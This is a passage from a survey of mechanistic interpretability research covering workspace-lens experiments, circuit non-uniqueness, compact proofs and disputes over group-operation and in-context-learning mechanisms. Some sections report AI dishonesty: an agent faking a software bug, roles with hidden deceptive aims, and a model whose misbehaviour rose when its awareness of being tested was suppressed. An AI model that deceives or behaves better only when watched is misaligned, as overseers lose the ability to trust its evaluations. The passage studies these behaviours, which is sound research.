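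Gurnee and colleagues also built a representation of each unspoken word without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the word. They split this representation into its J-space part, typically 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and the remainder. Across 90 prompts, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of cases, and swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent. When they held the word's lens coordinates at their original values while swapping the remainder, its success rate fell to 6 per cent. The remainder therefore seems to act mostly by changing the J-space in later layers.

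The workspace account also predicts that some tasks should not depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote Spanish. Results were similar across eight passages. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes this as two routes for using the same fact. The result shows that the swap can disrupt one route without disrupting the other, but it does not show that every route through the J-space belongs to a single workspace.

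In a broader test, they removed the ten most active lens vectors at each position, except those for tokens the model was about to output. In the strongest version, accuracy on prompts like the spider example fell almost to zero. The model judged sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions almost as well as before, but it became much worse at translating and summarising. School arithmetic suffered less when the model could write out its steps, as one would expect if writing replaced some of the J-space's normal work.

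### Responses from outside Anthropic

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses that Anthropic invited. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research because it gives them a version of the theory whose mechanism they can test. They also list ways the model differs from the brain, including its lack of dedicated workspace neurons and of signals that circulate within a single pass through the network.

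One of their objections was that the paper had not shown *ignition*. In the brain, information near the threshold of awareness either enters the workspace fully or does not enter it, and Dehaene and Naccache suggested testing models with ambiguous inputs. Gurnee and colleagues then replaced the starting vector of a country's name with a mixture of two countries,

(1 − α)e_B + αe_A.

In early layers, the activation shifted gradually as α increased. Starting a little over a third of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. This matches the prediction, but the part of the activation outside the J-space also switched, only slightly less sharply. Gurnee and colleagues also cite earlier work that found similarly sharp boundaries in the middle layers of language models, so abrupt switching may be a general property of these layers.

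Another added experiment is more specific to the J-space. It used sentences that imply a concept, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre, which implies France. After the lens vector for "France" was removed from the earlier workspace layers, the model could still name the country. But when told to name a *different* country, it said "France" at about five times its usual rate. Removing the vector for another country had a smaller effect. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to how the prefrontal cortex suppresses an automatic response.

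In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, accept that models have a privileged set of representations. They are less sure that these representations share a mechanism, as a workspace would require. The lens selects vectors for their influence on the output, so it should find influential vectors even if each works by a different mechanism. This objection applies to the evidence that lens vectors affect many parts of the network, but less to the contrast between the author question and the continuation, because the vectors were the same in both.

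### Counterfactual reflection training

Gurnee and colleagues derived a further prediction from their account. If a model reasons silently with representations of what it could say, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there, even if nobody asks. They tested this with *counterfactual reflection training* on Claude Haiku 4.5:

1. Run the model on 10,000 tasks and stop each run at a random turn.
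2. Add a question that asks the model to reflect, such as what the most honest thing to do would be.
3. Have the model write a reflection with the help of 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave.
4. Remove the principles and fine-tune the model to produce the reflection, without training it on any other part of the run.

Neither evaluation asked the model to reflect. In the first, the model had to summarise progress after taking over from an agent that had failed to find a software bug and faked one. In the second, it played a professional whose instructions contained a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating legal risks to earn higher fees. Another language model graded the answers from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest). After training, dishonesty fell on both evaluations, and words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" became more prominent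 in the lens before the model began to answer.

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the lens vectors for the ethical and reflective words that had become more prominent, 176 in the first test and 63 in the second. The table gives average dishonesty scores.

| Test | Original model | Original, vectors removed | Trained model | Trained, vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faked bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
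| Hidden aim | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the faked-bug test, removing the vectors undid most of the improvement and did not affect the original model, so general damage from the removal is unlikely to explain the result. The second test is less clear, because removing the vectors made the original model more dishonest too. The trained model's advantage over the original fell from 0.33 to 0.25 after the removal, so about three quarters of it did not depend on these vectors.

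### Could ordinary transfer explain the result?

A simpler explanation is that the training made the model more honest in general. It learned from thousands of passages in which it reasoned about honesty in the first person, and values learned from one kind of text may affect other behaviour without any shared workspace. Gurnee and colleagues themselves relate their result to *out-of-context reasoning*, in which a model applies what it learned from training text to prompts that don't include it.

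Both explanations predict that the model will behave more honestly. The change in the lens's output is also unsurprising under both, because the lens measures what a model is disposed to say and the training taught it to say these words in similar situations. But the change was not inevitable, because the model could have learned to think about ethics only after reading the reflection question.

The effect of removing the vectors is more informative, because it counts against the possibility that the training only taught the model a more candid style of summary, unrelated to these concepts. But a model that had become more honest through ordinary transfer might also rely on its representations of honesty. The smaller effect on the hidden-aim test fits ordinary transfer at least as well, because the model improved greatly there while depending less on the selected vectors. Dehaene and Naccache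 write that the method reshapes the contents of the workspace "specifically and directly", which is too strong because the training changed the model's weights and nothing confined its effects to the J-space.

Gurnee and colleagues do not report removing the same number of unrelated lens vectors, or training a model on similar ethical text without the interruptions. The second comparison would show whether the reflections have to occur in the middle of a task.

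A more distinctive prediction would specify which behavior the training should leave unchanged. In another of their experiments, swapping numbers in the J-space changed Sonnet 4.5's answer when they asked how many characters were in a line, but not where it broke the line. If the workspace account is right, training a model to give a wrong count when interrupted should change its later reasoning about the length of a line but not its line breaks. Measuring honesty doesn't provide this contrast, because both explanations predict that honesty will increase.

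## Criteria for choosing between accounts that pass the same tests

Two accounts may assign a behaviour to different parts of a network, or to different algorithms, and still pass every test anyone has run. In a very small network, researchers can list all the accounts of a given kind and count how many pass.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained MLPs with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways, starting from circuits or from algorithms.

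Starting from circuits, they deleted every combination of neurons and connections and kept each remaining subnetwork that still computed XOR perfectly. In their main example, this left 85 circuits. They worked through each circuit layer by layer, listing the logic gates each neuron might compute. They accepted a gate if a threshold on the neuron's activation separated the cases where the gate gives 1 from those where it gives 0. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of about 45,500.

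A circuit from another network of the same size shows how the same computation can have several interpretations. Its output neuron takes as input the values p and q of two earlier neurons. The table compares two gates that the output neuron might compute.

| Input bits | p | q | "Not p" | "q and not p" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
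| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both gates fit because no input makes p and q both 0. An experimenter could set both neurons to low values and see which gate predicts the output. The search that started from circuits included no such interventions, so some of the 45,500 explanations might fail this test.

Méloux and colleagues started from algorithms. They wrote XOR as a formula with intermediate steps, matched the steps to groups of neurons, and kept the matches with an IIA of 100 per cent. Two formulas gave 159 perfect minimal mappings ("minimal" means that nested versions of a mapping were not counted separately). These explanations are harder to dismiss because they all passed intervention tests.

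Some of them may still be the same explanation in different words. In the network with p and q, 4 of 56 formulas had perfect mappings. Two of these were

¬(A ∧ B) ∧ (A ∨ B) and ¬((A ∧ B) ∨ ¬(A ∨ B)),

where ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". Both formulas match the same neurons and differ only in whether a neuron's high or low value counts as 1. The disagreement about location is more substantial, since either of two first-layer neurons could stand for A ∨ B.

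### From XOR to language models

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Training one network to compute several gates at once instead reduced the number of explanations, which fell between one gate and four, then levelled off. The researchers had expected a fall because a network that computes more gates has fewer spare neurons. Language models learn far more tasks, which might narrow the choice of explanations, but they also have far more components.

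Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger MLP to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could enumerate circuits only in its last few layers, where they found 3,209. Each one still works when joined to the complete earlier layers, so the whole network has at least 3,209 circuits. Many might differ only in connections that hardly matter, so they may not all perform different computations.

Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model, but finding two very different ones would be enough to show that a circuit is not unique. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines strong non-uniqueness as the existence of two circuits that each nearly match the model's accuracy but share few connections. The two dissimilar Llama circuits for the greater-than task do not meet this definition, because neither matched the model closely. The XOR results prove that perfect scores on these tests do not guarantee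 a unique explanation, but they give no estimate of how many good rivals an account of a language model has.

### Simplicity

A natural way to break a tie is to prefer the simpler account. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) include simplicity in a list of *explanatory virtues*, properties that they think make an explanation more likely to be true. They take the list from several traditions in the philosophy of science. They first require an account to be causal and testable, then give most weight to simplicity, success on new data, and being hard to vary.

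The simplicity of an account can be measured in at least three ways. *Parsimony* counts the things the account mentions, *conciseness* is the number of bits needed to write it down, and *complexity* is the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank accounts differently. An account with two attention heads that follow an elaborate rule is more parsimonious than one with five heads that each copy a word, but it may take more bits to write down. Conciseness also depends on the language. XOR takes one symbol in a language that has a symbol for it, but several in a language that has only "and", "or" and "not".

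The choice of simplicity measure matters. SAE training usually rewards parsimony by keeping few latents active at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that minimising description length instead avoided unwanted splitting of latents and gave a principled way to choose the dictionary size. But simplicity did not single out one explanation in the XOR networks. Méloux and colleagues ask whether anyone should reject an entirely different explanation because it has one more node.

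### Matching the steps as well as the answer

Simplicity can also favour an account that predicts the answers well but gets the steps wrong. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) describes an example in a two-layer transformer trained on 2-SAT. The input is a formula such as (x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂), and the task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes the whole formula true. The formulas had ten bracketed pairs and up to five variables, so there were at most 32 possible assignments. The model was right 99.76 per cent of the time.

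According to Palumbo and colleagues, the first layer combines the two terms in each bracket. In the second layer, 34 neurons respond to formulas that particular assignments make true, and strong activity in any of these neurons produces the answer "satisfiable". Palumbo and colleagues compared two descriptions of these neurons. The simpler one lists assignments for each neuron and predicts that the neuron will be active if any of them makes the formula true. The other uses a decision tree, which allows an assignment that makes the formula true to lower a neuron's activity.

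They tested the descriptions against four *axioms*. These require a function α that translates activations into the account's terms and a function γ that translates back. For each step i, with an error rate of at most ε:

- *Prefix equivalence*: running the account from the start to step i gives the state that α reads from the network.
- *Component equivalence*: the account's step i gives that state when it starts from the network's own previous state.
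- *Prefix replaceability*: replacing the network's first i steps with the account's, using γ, leaves the answer unchanged.
- *Component replaceability*: replacing step i alone leaves the answer unchanged.

Checking components one at a time is not enough because errors can accumulate. Ten steps that are each wrong 5 per cent of the time could together be wrong up to half the time. The table gives upper limits on the error rates for the 34 neurons, with 95 per cent confidence.

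| Description of the neurons | Wrong internal state (%) | Answer changed by replacement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| List of assignments | 30.9 | 0.29 |
| Decision tree | 18.2 | 1.28 |

The decision tree predicts the neurons better than the list does, but a researcher who checked only the answers would choose the list. Close agreement on answers is weak evidence about the model's steps, because any correct 2-SAT program would match this model's answers about 99.8 per cent of the time, whatever steps it used.

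The axioms depend on the choice of α and γ. Palumbo and colleagues chose a γ that sets active neurons to 2, well above the threshold of 0.5 that α uses. Without this amplification, replacement changed up to 13.5 per cent of answers for the list and 24.9 per cent for the tree. When they checked a published account of a network that does modular addition, one step matched perfectly if they treated states with the same later effects as equal, but never matched if they rounded the values to one decimal place.

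### Predicting new inputs and interventions

An account can fit existing results because researchers adjusted it to fit them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore separate accuracy, P(x_T | E), from *fruitfulness*, P(x_I | E), where E is the explanation, x_T is the data used to develop it and x_I is data that came later. They also call an explanation *hard to vary* if no small edit improves

log P(x_T | E) − k(E),

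where k measures complexity. Suppose a researcher explains every failed ablation by saying that a backup must have taken over. With that addition the account can absorb almost any result, so its fit is weak evidence. Naming the backup head in advance and predicting what happens when it cannot respond, as Gong and colleagues did, makes the account much easier to refute.

New predictions can distinguish rival accounts only where the accounts predict different results. The two gates in the XOR circuit give different outputs only when p and q are both 0, and no input produces that state. A researcher who wants to explain only ordinary processing could reasonably call the difference irrelevant. Makelov and Wu disagreed over the same issue in the case of dormant directions.

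An account that fails to predict results on new inputs may be narrow rather than false. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests circuits found on one kind of indirect object sentence on other kinds. In GPT-2, a circuit that edge attribution patching (EAP) found using sentences with two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. This drop is hard to interpret because the circuit already reproduced the model's behavior poorly on the sentences used to find it.

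### Accounting for the parts left out

Méloux and colleagues suggest that a stricter standard, the full theory of causal abstraction, could reduce the number of rival explanations. It requires an account to cover all of a network's states, so a researcher who leaves out a component has to give a causal reason.

The usual check is to remove the circuit and test its *complement*, the rest of the model. *Query Circuits* (2025) applies this check to circuits for single prompts. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the complements had faithfulness scores of about 0.1 to 0.2, similar to those of random circuits. This supports the claim that the model depends on something in the proposed circuits.

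A low score after the circuit is removed does not show that every part of the circuit is necessary, because removing one essential connection may be enough to cause the failure. A high score does not refute the circuit either, because the rest of the model may contain a backup. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion helps with backups, but nobody can test every possible removal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that faithfulness, completeness and minimality can conflict, so a circuit that does best on one may have to do worse on another.

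### Stability across data and seeds

An account of how a model does a task should not change with each new sample of prompts, but a stable account can still be uninformative. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Circuits made of whole components were similar from one example to the next, but they were also similar for unrelated tasks, because they consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. Circuits made of single neurons differed between tasks but also varied from example to example. Choosing by stability would favour the whole-component circuits, even though they reveal little about how the model does any particular task.

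Instability is not conclusive either. As Bayat Makou and colleagues found, circuits with different connections can carry out the same computation.

Researchers can also test an account on networks trained from other random seeds. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63 (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024). They worked out a mechanism in one transformer, then measured its main features in all 151. In this mechanism, a single attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

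An account that holds across so many seeds is unlikely to describe something peculiar to one network. A failure to transfer would be less informative, because networks trained from different seeds may solve the same task differently.

### Proof length

Gross and colleagues then used the account to prove that a network's accuracy is at least some value b. Running the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs would prove its exact accuracy, but this takes a huge amount of computation and no understanding of the network. A good account should allow a much shorter proof with a bound that is still close to the true accuracy. The two parts of the measure are therefore the number of arithmetic operations in the proof and b divided by the true accuracy.

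Splitting the network into a path that determines where to attend, a path that copies, and a direct path from input to output can shorten the proof. Gross and colleagues showed that if such a transformer is correct on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be correct on other sequences made from the same numbers.

Even shorter proofs use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. These proofs assume that whatever the account does not explain takes its worst-case values. This is a much harsher form of ablation than replacing the unexplained parts with an average, but it yields a guarantee. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

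| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92 |
| Split the network into paths | 34 million | 95.31 |
| Also use the account of attention | 2 million | 70.2 |
| The same, with cruder worst cases | 2 million | 34.9 |

The proofs in the last two rows differ in how they add up worst cases. If two terms depend on the same number, a crude proof may use 5 for it in one term and 60 in the other, even though it can't be both. A better proof reduces this mismatch. A weak bound may therefore come from a crude proof rather than a wrong account.

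Some evidence suggests that the measure tracks how faithful an account is. Several proofs simplify the network by treating attention's dependence on size as a single direction. Among proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter for networks that fit this simplification more closely, though even in the group where this relationship was clearest, closeness of fit explained only 41 per cent of the variation in tightness.

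The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors add up. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and two of the attention head's matrices, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why errors in a real network tend not to build up.

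Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple, and researchers have since used them on networks that learn group operations. Nobody yet knows how to get useful bounds for much larger models, so researchers cannot currently use compact proofs to choose between competing accounts of a chatbot.

### When two accounts are the same

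Researchers have to establish that two accounts differ before choosing between them. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The two XOR formulas are equivalent by this definition as long as we may relabel a neuron's 1 as 0.

Whether two networks share an account depends on how detailed the account is. If accounts specify only inputs and outputs, all correct accounts of a task are equivalent. If they specify every weight, two networks share an account only if they are identical. It also depends on which alignment maps are allowed, because a theorem by Sutter and colleagues implies that, with unrestricted maps, almost any correct network implements any algorithm for its task.

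Sun and Toneva's test, *congruity*, compares two networks without requiring an explicit description of either one's algorithm. It makes variants of each network by altering components outside the relevant circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. It then checks whether each network's activations resemble those of its own variant at least as closely as those of the other network. Two sets of activations count as similar if a linear map can turn one into the other. If f is the average number of times the answer is yes, out of two, then

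congruity = 1 − |f − 1|.

When each network is as similar to the other network as to its own variant, each answer is equally likely to go either way, so f and congruity are both about 1. When each network is always more similar to its own variant than to the other network, f is 2 and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting, and trained 100 networks to follow each. Congruity was high between networks trained on the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The measure thus distinguished the procedures and also reflected how closely related they were.

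On the indirect object task, earlier work found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one across Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This pattern is weaker evidence of a shared algorithm, because models in one family also have similar architectures and training data, which could also make their activations similar. The test also depends on knowing which components lie outside the circuit, so any mistakes in finding the circuit can affect its results.

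### One true account or a useful one

Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers should spend less effort on finding complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) recommends judging interpretability by its success on *proxy tasks*, measurable problems that stand in for a larger goal. The team had spent much of 2024 improving SAEs' reconstruction scores, but they say they learned more from tasks that tested what SAEs were good for. For example, they tested whether classifiers built on SAEs would work better on unfamiliar data and found that they mostly did not.

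Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model no longer showed misaligned behaviour in these tests, but it had also become better at recognising when it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for this awareness, built from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The researchers understood little of the mechanism, and sparse autoencoders worked no better than this simple method.

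In this example, researchers still have to choose between causal accounts. Subtracting the direction might have revealed misbehaviour that the model was hiding, or it might have caused misbehaviour as a side effect. Nanda and colleagues call this a core difficulty of such work. They also count predicting the result of an intervention as a proxy task. Under their approach, researchers must still rule out rival explanations, but only those that would change what someone should do.

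*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the search for full understanding. It argues mainly that people who know why a method works can better predict when it will fail, especially in future models that differ from current ones. The essay cites circuits with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, for behaviours roughly as complex as the indirect object task. These circuits come from networks trained to have few connections, so they do not yet explain existing models. The essay also concedes that every current method scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding.

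In a reply to the essay, one reader doubts that anyone could perfectly answer even one question about a model, because they would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere invalidates the answer. On the other side, a commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that nobody could have planned discoveries like Newton's or Darwin's around their expected uses.

The two views differ most when rival accounts do equally well on the task at hand. For example, the one-step substitute for the Boolean network predicts answers on ordinary inputs as well as the true account does, but it is no help in editing the intermediate results. Usefulness is therefore a reasonable criterion for a stated purpose, but it gives little assurance that an account will serve a different one.

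### Stating the assumptions

To choose between accounts, readers also need to know what each one assumes. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, call these *identification assumptions*, the conditions under which a result supports a particular causal claim. For example, a large patching effect supports a proposed pathway only if the patch did not activate a dormant one. Lin and Liu argue that papers often report a good score instead of stating these assumptions.

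In an audit of ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing, none had a section devoted to identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a score as causal support without stating the assumptions separately, and three more did so partially. The other two, which kept scores and assumptions apart, were mainly critiques of existing methods.

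Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person coded them, so the counts are not estimates for the whole field. Some of the coding is debatable. They list Wang and colleagues' paper on the indirect object circuit as having no test that could falsify its assumptions, but the team searched for violations of completeness and reported finding some.

A larger audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated sections. But the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they could hardly have found one in the main text. The count of papers that substituted a score for assumptions ranged from 19 to 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

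Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if an assumption failed. They acknowledge that such lists could become boilerplate and ask reviewers to distinguish real tests from formalities. For the indirect object circuit, the list would include the assumptions that no other pathway does the same job and that patching does not activate a parallel one. Someone who doubted the account would then know which pathways to look for.

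## Three disputes between rival accounts

Researchers have disagreed about how small networks multiply permutations, which attention heads produce in-context learning, and whether to explain language models through neurons or through features learned by a second model. Both sides of each dispute had evidence, so the useful experiments were those where the two accounts predicted different results.

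### Multiplying permutations

There are six ways to rearrange three cards in positions 1, 2 and 3, counting the one that leaves them alone. Performing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the same six, and one of the six can undo any of them. These properties make the six rearrangements a *group*, called S₃. The product xy means applying y first, then x.

In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer that had learned to multiply in groups such as S₅, the 120 rearrangements of five cards. The network receives x and y and gives a logit to every possible answer z. Each hidden neuron adds a value that depends on x to a value that depends on y,

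h = max(0, L(x) + R(y)),

and then raises or lowers the logit of each z in proportion to h.

Chughtai and colleagues explained these networks by *representations*. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each rearrangement so that ρ(xy) = ρ(x)ρ(y). For example, each rearrangement in S₃ corresponds to a rotation or reflection of an equilateral triangle with numbered corners, which can be written as a 2×2 matrix. On this account, the network turns x and y into matrices, multiplies them, and favours the answer whose matrix matches the product.

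Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same set-up for S₅ and S₆ and reached a different conclusion. Their account uses *subgroups*, subsets that are themselves groups. In S₃, the two rearrangements that leave the card in position 3 where it is form a subgroup. The *cosets* of this subgroup sort all six rearrangements into three pairs by where they send the card in position 3. The cosets of another subgroup, formed by multiplying from the other side, sort the rearrangements by which card they bring to position 1.

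A network can use these two ways of sorting to check whether xy moves the card in position 3 to position 1. This happens exactly when y moves that card to the position from which x moves a card to position 1. The table gives values of L and R that make this check possible.

| Position | L(x), if x brings the card here to position 1 | R(y), if y sends the card in position 3 here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
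| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 |

If y swaps the last two cards, the card in position 3 moves to position 2 and R(y) = 0. If x then swaps the first two cards, that card moves to position 1, so L(x) = 0 and the sum is 0. If x instead does nothing, L(x) = 1, the sum is 1, and the neuron is active because the card has stopped at position 2. The neuron is also inactive when the sum is negative, so the network needs a second one that computes max(0, −L(x) − R(y)). Both neurons are inactive only when the card reaches position 1.

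A network with such a check for every pair of positions can identify the product. S₅ has 25 pairs, and each neuron in effect helps rule out the answers that send one card to one place.

The two accounts differ over how many values L and R should take. A weighted sum of a matrix's entries can take a different value for each of the 120 rearrangements in S₅, whereas a neuron that sorts them by the position of one card needs only five values. Stander and colleagues found that almost every neuron took a small set of values that matched the cosets of some subgroup. This is evidence for the coset account, but it does not rule out the representation account, because a weighted sum with the right weights could also take only a few values.

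### Proving a combined account

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, showed that the weights have exactly this form. Put the corners of the triangle at

b₁ = (1, 0), b₂ = (−½, √3/2) and b₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

The matrix ρ(x) maps corners to corners, so for any fixed vector a, the weighted sum L(x) = b₁·ρ(x)a depends only on which card x brings to position 1. With a = (1, 1/√3), L takes the values 1, 0 and −1, as in the table. A neuron can therefore be both a weighted sum of matrix entries and constant on cosets, so the two descriptions of single neurons are compatible.

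Both earlier teams had overlooked how the neurons fit together. Wu and colleagues call a set of vectors that the matrices permute, like the three corners, a *ρ-set*. For S₅, the main example consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The network has a neuron for every pair of vectors (b, b′) in the set, and all of these neurons share the same a. Together they give the answer z a score of

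−Σ (b·ρ(z)b′) · max(0, b·ρ(x)a − a·ρ(y)b′),

where the sum runs over all pairs. This score depends on x, y and z only through the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes x. The combination leaves every card in place exactly when z = xy.

In the S₃ example, the correct answer scores 2, two wrong answers score 0.5 and the other three score −1. These scores are the same for every x and y. If each neuron had its own a, the margin between right and wrong answers could vary between input pairs, and a description of single neurons would not show whether the correct answer always scores highest.

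Real networks only approximate this formula, and they add up the outputs of several such groups of neurons. To test whether the approximation is good enough, Wu and colleagues used the method of Gross and colleagues to turn the explanation into a proof. A program builds an idealised network from the explanation and calculates the margin by which that network favours each correct answer. It then calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the ideal ones. If that limit is too small to overturn the margin, the real network must also give the correct answer. The formula's symmetry reduces the computation because the ideal margin is the same for all 14,400 pairs of inputs in S₅.

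The program has to return a valid lower bound even if the explanation is false, so a wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee but not make it false. For S₅, the program ran three times as fast as trying every input, and it guaranteed accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks. Wu and colleagues could not obtain a useful bound from either earlier explanation alone.

This is strong evidence that the combined account describes those 45 per cent of networks almost completely. The comparison with the earlier accounts is less secure, because the proponents of the new account also wrote the proofs for its rivals and may have missed better ones. But there is a good reason for those proofs to fail. The constant margin depends on the neurons sharing the vector a, which does not follow from knowing that each neuron uses cosets or matrix entries.

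The question remains open for the other 55 per cent of networks. Some may use a different mechanism, and others may use this one with errors too large for the proof to hold. Wu and colleagues had only preliminary results for groups whose representations need complex numbers, and they describe their account as a step towards unifying the earlier ones.

### Which heads drive in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form just as in-context learning improves, and that removing these heads from small models makes in-context learning worse. Many researchers concluded that induction heads were the main mechanism of in-context learning. Two later teams, Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues, proposed a different mechanism. They found that some attention heads carry a *function vector*, a compact summary of the task illustrated by a prompt's examples.

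On the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", an induction head would copy what came after an earlier "big", but there is no earlier "big", and the answer "small" does not occur in the prompt. A function vector would instead represent the instruction to give the opposite. Adding this vector to the model's activations can make it do the task even when the prompt has no examples.

That experiment shows that a function vector can produce the behaviour, but not that models rely on one when they do have examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, therefore compared the two kinds of head in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

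They gave every head two scores. For the induction score, they repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens and measured how much attention the head paid, at each repeated token, to the token that had followed it the first time. For the function-vector score, they began with prompts whose answers had been shuffled among the examples, so that the examples no longer illustrated the task. They replaced the head's output with its average over intact prompts for the same task and measured

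score = P(correct answer, head replaced) − P(correct answer, head unchanged).

The top 2 per cent of heads by induction score and the top 2 per cent by function-vector score did not overlap in seven models, and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the others. But the scores were related, since in most models function-vector heads were at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly for function vectors.

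This correlation could confound an ablation study. Removing the strongest induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors, so the damage might come from losing the function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt first removed the top heads of each kind without correcting for this overlap. Consistent with earlier work, removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads reduced it even more.

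They then repeated the experiment with *exclusion*. When they removed induction heads, they kept any head in the top 2 per cent for function vectors, and vice versa. They removed heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then tested the models on 19 tasks, with 100 ten-example prompts per task. They had not used any of these tasks to select the function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way did about as little damage as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still did substantial damage. This gap grew with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind of head had similar effects.

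The result is good evidence against the claim that few-shot performance in the larger models depends mainly on heads that do only induction. But the comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt chose those heads for their effect on the probability of correct answers in similar tasks, but chose induction heads by how they attend to random tokens, so we would expect the function-vector heads to matter more for answers. The remaining heads might also have compensated for the missing induction heads, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small.

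The dispute was partly about what "in-context learning" means. Olsson and colleagues measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt measured the accuracy of answers after a few examples. When they applied Olsson and colleagues' measure to models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads had the larger effect, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Both teams could therefore be right about the quantity they measured. Long texts repeat many names and phrases, and copying helps to predict these even if it does not help to infer a rule.

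The matched-compute study by Sabry and Belz seems to support the older view, since removing induction heads from their models harmed simple few-shot tasks more than removing random heads did. But they did not exclude induction heads that also carry function vectors, so their result resembles Yin and Steinhardt's first experiment rather than the one that excluded such heads.

Yin and Steinhardt tracked heads' induction and function-vector scores during training and found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads. Their induction scores rise early, then fall as their function-vector scores rise. No head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head. They speculate that induction makes it easier to learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, which then replaces it.

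Induction may come before function vectors without being necessary for them. If it is necessary, preventing induction should delay or prevent function vectors. The Hapax models count against a strong version of the proposal, because they learned to infer rules from examples with fewer and weaker induction heads. Measuring function-vector scores throughout a Hapax run would show whether function-vector heads formed without an induction stage or whether the models solved the tasks in another way.

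### The case for learned features

The third dispute is about which units an account should mention. In the early 2010s, researchers began to notice that single neurons in image models respond to unrelated things, a property called *polysemanticity*. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a 2013 study in which Szegedy and colleagues found neurons in vision models no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. If that holds in general, neurons are no better as units than random combinations of them.

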